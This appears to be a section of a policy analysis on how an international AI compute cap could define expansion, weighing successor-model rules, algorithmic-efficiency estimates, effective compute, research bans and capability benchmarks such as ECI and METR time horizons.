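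California's SB 53 counts a frontier model's original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that starts with a model of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 2 × 10²⁵ therefore crosses the threshold of 10²⁶. The frozen party's model has already crossed it, so the remaining question is when the party must publish a new report. The law requires one for a "substantially modified" version. It lets each large developer explain in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial, but a cap could not leave that decision to the party it restrains.

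The definition in SB 53 may also change. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it. The department has to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

Scher and colleagues are much stricter. They set a general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which the party's chips would reach in 42 minutes. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B took three and a half times the post-training limit.

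A separate limit lets owners of existing models make small updates. Many of these models already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cumulative count would prohibit any update at all. A separate limit also accounts for the large effect that a little post-training can have. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 percent on a test of school mathematics after further training that used about 2 percent of its original compute. They also cite an estimate that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 20 percent of its compute in post-training. Both shares are below the threshold in the EU's one-third test.

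For the limit to work, it must apply to all post-training of a model combined. If it applied to each run separately, a party could carry out a hundred runs of 10²³ FLOP in three days on the hypothetical fleet, adding 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

### When a successor is the same system

Arms treaties allowed replacements largely because weapons wear out, but model weights do not. A party can copy them exactly, store them and run them on new chips, so it never needs a successor merely to keep what it has. It may still have good reasons to want one, since the old model's knowledge becomes outdated, attackers find ways around its safeguards, and a newer design may be cheaper to run. These are reasons to improve the model, so the party has a weaker claim to a generous replacement rule than a navy with an ageing battleship.

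The EU's broad idea of a single lifecycle works for its purpose, because the original developer keeps its duties through every update. If a cap prohibited new models but allowed changes to old ones, the same idea would let a party keep training indefinitely without creating a "new" model. Under a limit on cumulative compute, whether a model was new would matter much less, since all the FLOP would count either way. The party could then update its old model only if the limit exceeded the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP it had already used.

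The nearest existing rule for a like-for-like successor is in the EU's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, allow a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It can then skip the independent external evaluation it would otherwise need. The comparison applies to one kind of risk at a time, such as help with cyberattacks, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

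- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant standard tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, for example in design, behaviour, safeguards or access to tools, could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

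This resembles SALT II in that a model must pass on every feature, but the test on scores works in only one direction, so a model that scores lower than its reference passes. Training compute is not a condition, so the frozen party could train a successor with twice as many FLOP and still claim that it was similarly safe, if the scores and other comparisons supported the claim.

Samwald and colleagues also restrict which models can serve as a reference. The reference must have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

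The requirement for a full assessment appears to prevent a chain of small improvements in which each new model is the reference for the next. A model that skipped part of the assessment would have to complete it before serving as a reference. But a more capable model can become a reference once its developer has fully assessed it and accepted its risks, so the baseline can rise over time. That suits a code for managing risk but not a freeze. The code also leaves the comparison to the developer. Under a cap, the other parties would want to see the test results and have a say in which differences were material.

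### A tolerance for successors

A cap could instead copy the rule for missiles and treat a successor as equivalent if its training compute is within, say, 5 percent of the old model's. This would avoid disputes over trivial differences, since few training runs use exactly the planned number of FLOP. But the tolerance would be hard to enforce at present, because the two standard methods of estimating training compute give results that differ by much more than 5 percent.

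A small percentage of a very large model's training compute is still a lot of compute. For the party's model, 5 percent is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times what Scher and colleagues estimate for all of DeepSeek-R1's training. Using that much to post-train the old model might make it much more capable. An allowance for post-training would therefore have to be separate from the tolerance for a full retraining, and much smaller.

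Small updates also accumulate. If each version may use 5 percent more compute than the one before it, a party that updates its model every month can double its training compute in fifteen months.

A fixed baseline like SALT II's is not enough for AI models, because a party could compare each update with the original and ignore the updates in between. Suppose each update may add up to a third of a model's training compute, a figure borrowed from the EU, and a party adds the full third each time. The table shows the resulting training compute as a multiple of the original.

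| How the rule measures an update | After three updates | After eight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Each update compared with the latest version | 2.4 times | 10 times |
| Each update compared separately with the original | 2.0 times | 3.7 times |
| All updates added up and compared with the original | 1.33 times | 1.33 times |

Under the last rule, the party uses its whole allowance on the first update and can make no more. The European Commission compares a modification with "the original model" but has no rule for adding up a series of modifications by different companies. If each company compared its own modification with the original, the second row would apply. The model could then end up with several times its initial training compute without any company adding more than a third of that initial amount.

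Under a running total from a fixed baseline, a party that had used up its allowance might discover a dangerous flaw in its model and be unable to retrain the model to remove it. The parties could reserve a small allowance for safety repairs and require evidence that the repaired model is no more capable than before. They could also agree to move the baseline, as long as they recorded the change as an increase in the cap.

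### Should every larger successor count as expansion?

The simplest rule is that a successor counts as expansion whenever its training compute exceeds the old model's by more than the measurement error. An important advantage of this rule is that a developer can apply it before training starts, by calculating the FLOP from the planned number of weights and tokens, whereas it can only forecast what the finished model will be able to do. The EU relies on this when it requires developers to estimate a model's training compute before the large pretraining run begins.

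There is also good evidence that more compute generally produces better models. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute predicted text better. A rule that allowed "slightly larger" successors would therefore allow an unknown increase in risk.

The objection is that a model trained with more compute is not necessarily more dangerous. Training compute predicts average performance across many tasks much better than performance on any one of them, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, and a cap may be meant mainly to limit one, such as designing a biological weapon. Some large models are also plainly harmless in this respect. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to predict the weather, which is not a general-purpose model despite its size. Society may also adapt to a capability that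 was dangerous when it first appeared, for instance by using AI to find and fix the software flaws that attackers exploit.

The objection justifies some exceptions, but it does not show that larger general-purpose successors are safe. It also supports a stricter limit on small changes, because if size is an unreliable guide to danger, a successor of equal size may be more dangerous. The mathematics result, for example, was a large gain from very little compute.

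The AI Act offers a possible compromise. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", but its developer can try to show that it doesn't. The developer bears the burden of proof and remains subject to the extra duties while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because they reduce the risk from a capable model without making it less capable.

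A cap could treat a larger successor as expansion unless the party proved otherwise. The party would need to prove this before training, when it can only forecast the model's abilities, because once there is a finished model to test, someone could copy or steal its weights. For a general-purpose successor, a forecast that was too low would let the party build a model the cap was meant to prevent. An exemption for a narrow purpose, such as weather prediction, is safer because inspectors could examine the training data and design in advance.

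## Efficiency gains under a fixed compute limit

A rule that counts every larger successor model as expansion still allows the frozen party to build a better model of the same size with a more efficient training method. Another party with a much smaller compute allowance could use that method to match the frozen party's old model. How a compute limit should be written depends on how fast training efficiency improves.

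### Effective compute

Researchers combine the size of a training run and the quality of its methods in one quantity, effective compute:

E = C × A

Effective compute is A × C, where C is the training compute and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, when A equals 1. Suppose that a year after that date, a new method needs only a sixth as many FLOP for the same performance. A is then 6, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount the old method would have needed to match its performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes both better algorithms and better training data in the gain.

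The same reasoning gives the time for which a fixed limit keeps a particular result out of reach. Suppose the result takes R FLOP today, the limit is L, and efficiency improves by a factor of g every year. After t years the result takes R / gᵗ FLOP. The limit stops preventing it when this equals L, so gᵗ = R / L, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(R / L) / ln(g)

The lowest limit in the published proposals is 10²⁴ FLOP, from Scher and colleagues. The frozen party's model used 500 times that much compute, and ln(500) is about 6.21. The table applies four published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain.

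| Yearly gain | FLOP needed to match the model after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.5 years |

The yearly efficiency gain matters more than the exact limit. Cutting the limit to 10²³ FLOP would add 2.1 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, but less than seven months if it improved sixtyfold.

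### Where the estimates come from

In an early measurement of image classifiers, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 per year. The paper notes that this measure leaves out new capabilities. If no earlier method could realistically produce a result, the calculated reduction in compute is astronomically large and has little meaning. The erosion formula is likewise limited to results whose current compute requirements can be estimated.

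The threefold estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on standard collections of text. It fits an equation relating a model's prediction error to its number of parameters, its amount of training data and its date. The date term captures the improvement that size and data don't explain. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the limit in the example would last between 3.7 and 10.5 years.

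That work covers only pretraining and ends in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses newer models and a broader measure of ability. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The paper estimates the effect of compute from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in each family share methods and data but differ in size, and on average ten times the compute added about 0.39 points. The paper also estimates that, with the effect of compute subtracted, the scores of leading models rose by about 0.30 points a year. Gaining 0.30 points by scale alone would take about six times the compute, which is where the sixfold estimate comes from.

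The weak point is the estimate of compute's contribution, which rests on twelve models. The estimated yearly efficiency gain is 4 times using only the Llama 2 family and 20 times using only the Llama 3.1 family, and the full range is 1 to 50 times. A gain of 1 time means no improvement, so in that case the limit would never weaken.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on a composite index of ten tests, Scher identified the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the required compute fell. The median decline across the scores was 16-fold per year. A mean that subjectively gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold. Individual results ranged widely, from about 2-fold per year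 at one score to 30,000-fold at another. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable. He also thought the method overstates progress because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and newer models make up for less training by reasoning longer before they answer. But he agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress. His forecast for one DeepSeek model implied that the compute needed to match it would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

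The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left out post-training, which has since become a major source of improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled from larger ones, while Scher included them, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones anyway. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly others can match a result after someone has achieved it. Followers have an advantage because they know the result is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs.

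Catch-up is the right measure for the example because the party's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model already exists and could help to train its smaller equivalent. A cap that counted the parent's compute would remove much of that advantage. Catch-up rates are a poor guide to how soon a capped party could surpass the best existing model, since distillation helps a small model approach its parent but isn't enough by itself to surpass it. For results that nobody has achieved, the estimates of 3 and 6 are probably closer, though uncertain. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At those rates the limit would last 2.7 years, with a range of 1.6 to 9.

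### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by removing improvements from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Even with generous allowances for innovations they could not test, the total reduction stayed below a factor of 100. The equation fitted by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

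Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared methods at different sizes. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM for an easy target and 29 times as efficient for a harder one that took more compute. By extrapolation, the early transformer's advantage reaches 352 times at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023. Developers also learned to divide compute better between larger networks and more data, which matters more in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

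Some of the apparent progress from new methods came from a few old ones whose benefit grew as developers used more compute. A party under a fixed limit would not get that increase. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which algorithms improve capability only up to a level set by training compute. In this model, a party that had reached that level would gain nothing from better algorithms until the cap rose.

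Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have improved only about twentyfold in ten years, or 1.35 times a year. At that rate, the limit in the example would hold for 21 years. But 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred million times larger, and a run of that size already gets most of the transformer's advantage. The results are also extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, according to Epoch AI's article. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters.

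Researchers may also have found methods that suit large runs because their employers wanted large runs. A cap would give them a reason to look for methods that work well in runs below the cap. The finding makes the shortest times in the table less likely for a party that has to invent new methods within the limit, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

### The compute needed to invent new methods

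A cap might also slow efficiency gains by denying researchers the compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware, where the paper gave enough information.

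Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s at 40 percent utilisation could now run in three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP, often because they reorganised a calculation without changing its result, so testing them didn't require training a full model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. For example, developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

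Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. A cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have excluded only about half, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. GPT-2's level is roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in less than four days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is looser on both counts. It leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and it limits the size of each training run, not the total compute a laboratory uses for experiments.

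A cap may slow research more than this suggests. Published papers leave out failed experiments and the earlier work they built on. Many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a literature review which found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Among innovations that took a significant number of FLOP, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

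On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, and they could run a small cluster for longer. The catalogue also excludes post-training, where experiments have usually needed less compute. Barnett is a co-author of the draft treaty, and the result supports the treaty's case for restricting research as well as compute. But it is awkward for supporters of strict compute caps, because even strict caps would leave much of the research possible.

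### Keeping the limit fixed

The parties could accept efficiency gains. A limit in FLOP would then stay easy to state, and inspectors would not need to judge whose methods were better. The limit would still slow progress. On the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, leading models improved by about 0.55 points a year, and better methods would have supplied about 0.3 of that at constant compute. At the slower rate, an improvement as large as that from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years instead of about two.

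The objection is that such a cap slows progress without setting a ceiling on capability. The length of the delay depends on where the limit is set. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, training would have to become 500 times more efficient before anyone could rebuild the frozen party's model, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the limit were set at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the party's next model could be more capable on the first day of the agreement. Efficiency also improves unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. One discovery of that size would shorten the 5.7 years in the table to 3.9.

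A fixed limit is easiest to defend in a short agreement. If the parties want two years to work on safety, they may reasonably ignore efficiency gains and renegotiate at the end.

### Lowering the limit

Permitted effective compute stays constant only if the limit falls as fast as efficiency improves. The parties could write a schedule into the agreement, so that everyone knows the future limits and nobody has to renegotiate them every year. But they would have to choose the rate in advance, from estimates that disagree by more than a factor of ten. If the limit fell threefold a year while efficiency improved sixfold, permitted effective compute would still double annually. If the two rates were reversed, it would halve annually, and the agreement would soon prohibit training models less capable than ones it had previously allowed.

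A falling limit also becomes harder to enforce, because smaller groups of chips can reach it. If the 16-H100 limit on unmonitored hardware fell threefold a year, it would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years. If it fell sixteenfold a year, that would take one year. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually matter, and they doubt that monitoring those would be feasible or desirable.

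The alternative is to let a governing body adjust the limit as evidence comes in, which avoids committing to a guess. Scher and colleagues allow their thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect, and they put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. This has the same problem as the arms control commissions. If the two governments disagree, nothing changes, and here inaction favours whoever benefits from a loose limit. The drafters could reverse that default by having the limit fall automatically unless the council votes to keep it.

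The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block. The Act names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. However, the Act's aim in allowing changes is to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, so the Commission could raise it if the leading models keep growing, even though correcting for efficiency gains requires lowering a cap.

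Either method needs a rule for models that developers trained legally under an earlier limit. The sensible choice is to apply each new limit only to later training, because otherwise every reduction would outlaw models already in use.

### Capping effective compute

A cap on effective compute (E) would seem to solve the problem, because a party at the cap that doubled its efficiency would have to halve its FLOP. AI companies have used effective compute in their own rules, though only to decide when to test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published later that year, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer that keeps its training FLOP constant crosses a fourfold trigger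 about every nine months and a twofold one about every five.

Neither company relies on those triggers now. OpenAI's 2025 revision tied testing to planned releases and substantial increases in capability, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite centred on published risk reports. A rough multiple was good enough for scheduling tests, because a developer that misjudged it would only test too early or too late, but under a cap the same error would determine whether a training run was legal.

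The main objection is that nobody can observe efficiency (A) directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that analysts usually calculate it as the part of a capability increase that additional compute does not explain. An inspector would therefore have to test the finished model, convert its score into FLOP at the reference date's efficiency, and compare the result with the limit. This would be a cap on tested capability with an uncertain conversion added. A party could instead compare the old and new methods in small runs before training, but these would miss gains that appear only at scale.

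The measured gain in efficiency also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that all use the same efficient design and differ only in training compute, which grows at the historical rate of about 4.1 times a year. These models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, but their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. A party that moved from one year's model to the next would increase its effective compute 4.1 times measured against ordinary transformers and 6.7 times measured against LSTMs, without having invented anything. The agreement would have to name a reference method and a scale for the comparison, and parties with different histories would prefer different ones.

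### Restricting efficiency research

Scher and colleagues prefer to slow the growth of A at its source by prohibiting some research. They worry about the steady decline in required compute, about sudden advances that give little warning, and about new approaches to AI that might need far fewer chips. A related draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows what such a rule could look like. Its Article VIII covers the following research:

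- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable, or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient
- training methods that work across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better AI chips and better ways of manufacturing them

A division of the treaty's agency would class each activity as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor and report controlled activities, and the ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing. The division could revise the definitions as the field changed.

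Under this rule, the frozen party's development of the more efficient method would be a violation, even if it never trained a model with it. This has a practical advantage because a method, unlike a missile silo, can't be dismantled. Once researchers know it, they can use it in any later run, and if they publish it, so can everyone else.

The most obvious difficulty is the scope of Article VIII. It covers a technique that only reduces the electricity needed to answer a question, because the technique makes AI use more efficient, even though it leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Work on making models safer can also make them more useful. A ban on publication would also raise constitutional questions in the United States. The commentary on Article VIII cites a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government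 dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy was compatible with free speech.

Barnett's findings also count against a ban, since a few researchers with eight H100s could continue in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable, though testing an idea at scale would be easier to notice. Scher expects much of the ban's effect to come from the law itself, because most companies and researchers would obey it and investors would leave. The paper informally estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If the logarithm of the yearly gain fell in proportion to effort, a reduction to 10 percent would make every time in the table ten times longer, and the limit would hold for 22 years even with an original yearly gain of 16 times.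 Little evidence supports such a simple relationship, and AI systems that do research could replace many of the people who left.

A narrower version would regulate the methods used in training but not ideas. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could require monitored training runs to use only methods from an approved list. With both the FLOP and the methods fixed, effective compute would be roughly fixed too, and the parties would not have to measure it. But much of the gain may come from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a small-scale test in which improvements in datasets since 2019 contributed more than improvements in model design, although Patel and Han cautioned against a naive reading of the result. A party could therefore use only approved algorithms and still train a better model on better text, unless the list also specified the data.

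## Defining expansion by measured capability

Limits on chips, FLOP and training methods all leave gaps because none of them measures what a model can do. A cap on capability would close those gaps, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI favour versions of one. The argument for defining expansion this way has four steps:

1. States and companies would accept a cap because of what AI systems could do, such as help someone build a biological weapon.
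2. A change adds to that danger only if it lets a system do more.
3. The rules should count changes that add to the danger and leave the rest alone.
4. Expansion should therefore mean an increase in what a system can do.

Under this definition, the frozen party could replace its H100s with Rubins or discover a more efficient training method without expanding. It would expand only when it used them to produce a more capable system.

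The second step is too strong, because ten times as many copies of a model can do more damage even if each copy's abilities are unchanged. But compute is a poor guide to particular abilities, which can appear suddenly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

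Drafters could define expansion as a rise in a composite score, in the length of task a model can complete, or in a specific dangerous ability. A party accused of exceeding the cap will dispute the test result, so the test has to distinguish a real gain from measurement error clearly enough to support the accusation.

### A composite score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one number, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the method from Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper. A model doesn't need to be tested on every benchmark, because two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through a third that was tested on both.

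Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model to a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from the published results, then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that improves from 145 to 150 should therefore go from 48 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, but only from 49 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

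A cap could prohibit any model that scores above, say, 150 on an index that averages dozens of tests. A party could not easily distort that score by tuning its model for one test. But a model could become much better at breaking into computers without raising its score, if it also became slightly worse at everything else. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, and a cap could similarly set a limit for each field.

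The size of a step on the scale also depends on the statistical model. *General capability*, an online essay, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, so an AI model's score can change even if the model itself hasn't. The parties could prevent this by freezing the list of tests and the data, but then the tests would soon become too easy.

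OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 percent on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, so a better successor could hardly score higher on either. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula treats a rise from 98 to 99 percent as more than 3 ECI points, but a rise from 50 to 51 percent as only about 0.2. Small flaws in a test therefore matter most for the strongest models. If 3 percent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97 percent and appears to improve when someone corrects the answers. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent, so under a fixed list of tests, the most capable models might eventually have no ECI score.

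### A longer task horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

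chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 33 percent of four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model takes to do it, since models usually work several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

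Hours are easier for negotiators to understand than ECI points, but a tenfold increase does not always represent the same gain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A rule that counted every doubling as one unit of expansion would overstate some gains and understate others.

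The horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026, METR changed its task suite and testing software and recalculated the horizons of 14 existing models (METR 2026). GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Most of the new figures were within the old margins of error, but a rise like GPT-5's would have put a party at the limit over it even though its model hadn't changed. In March, METR revised its figures again to correct a statistical mistake.

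The gap is much wider between test tasks and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most, when METR's tests had already put one model at 16 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses an 80 percent success rate to compare horizons inferred from ECI scores with company data on real work. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary jobs, but a weaker objection to a cap, which could use an artificial scale as long as old and new models took the same test.

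The supply of hard tasks is a more serious problem for a cap. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reported, and METR considered measurements above that length unreliable. In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Testers can keep adding such tasks, but people have to mark them, and two parties to a cap could mark them differently.

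### A named danger

A danger threshold prohibits models with a specific harmful ability and leaves a party free to improve its models at tasks such as translation or medicine. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked, described such abilities, including enabling powerful cyberattacks and "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

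This definition comes closest to the purpose of a cap, but someone has to decide what "substantially" and "powerful" mean. To test a model against the biology clause, evaluators could compare what non-experts achieve with and without it. They couldn't let anyone make a real weapon, so they would have to use harmless substitute tasks and argue about how well those represent making one. A party could also improve its model right up to the threshold.

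A numerical threshold can still be hard to apply, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold when its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI and not from more compute. In August Anthropic said it had not met the threshold. It then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

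METR found a speedup of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, which left out some unreleased models. METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, in which case doubling that rate would not necessarily mean doubling the fastest earlier rate. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. The published numbers are consistent with all of these interpretations because the threshold lies well inside the confidence interval.

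Outsiders can't settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to keep that evidence from competitors. A rival government is unlikely to accept a ruling against itself, or in favour of the other side, based on evidence it can't see. Testing only released models would not help because, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, three of Anthropic's internal models were better than any available to the public.

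### Two scores for one model

A model takes a test through a harness, or scaffold, which is software that presents the task, passes on the model's actions and manages its memory. Changing the harness can affect the result more than switching to a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results, published on the same day. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. The table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

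| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored higher at the lowest reasoning setting than it did with the Standard harness at the highest. News reports nevertheless compared its 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter to the 7.8 percent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits making the same mistake. Astra scored 54.9 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness, and switching to the Provider Adapter added another 37.2. An inspector who compared only the 7.8 and 99.9 percent scores would attribute all 92.1 points to the new model.

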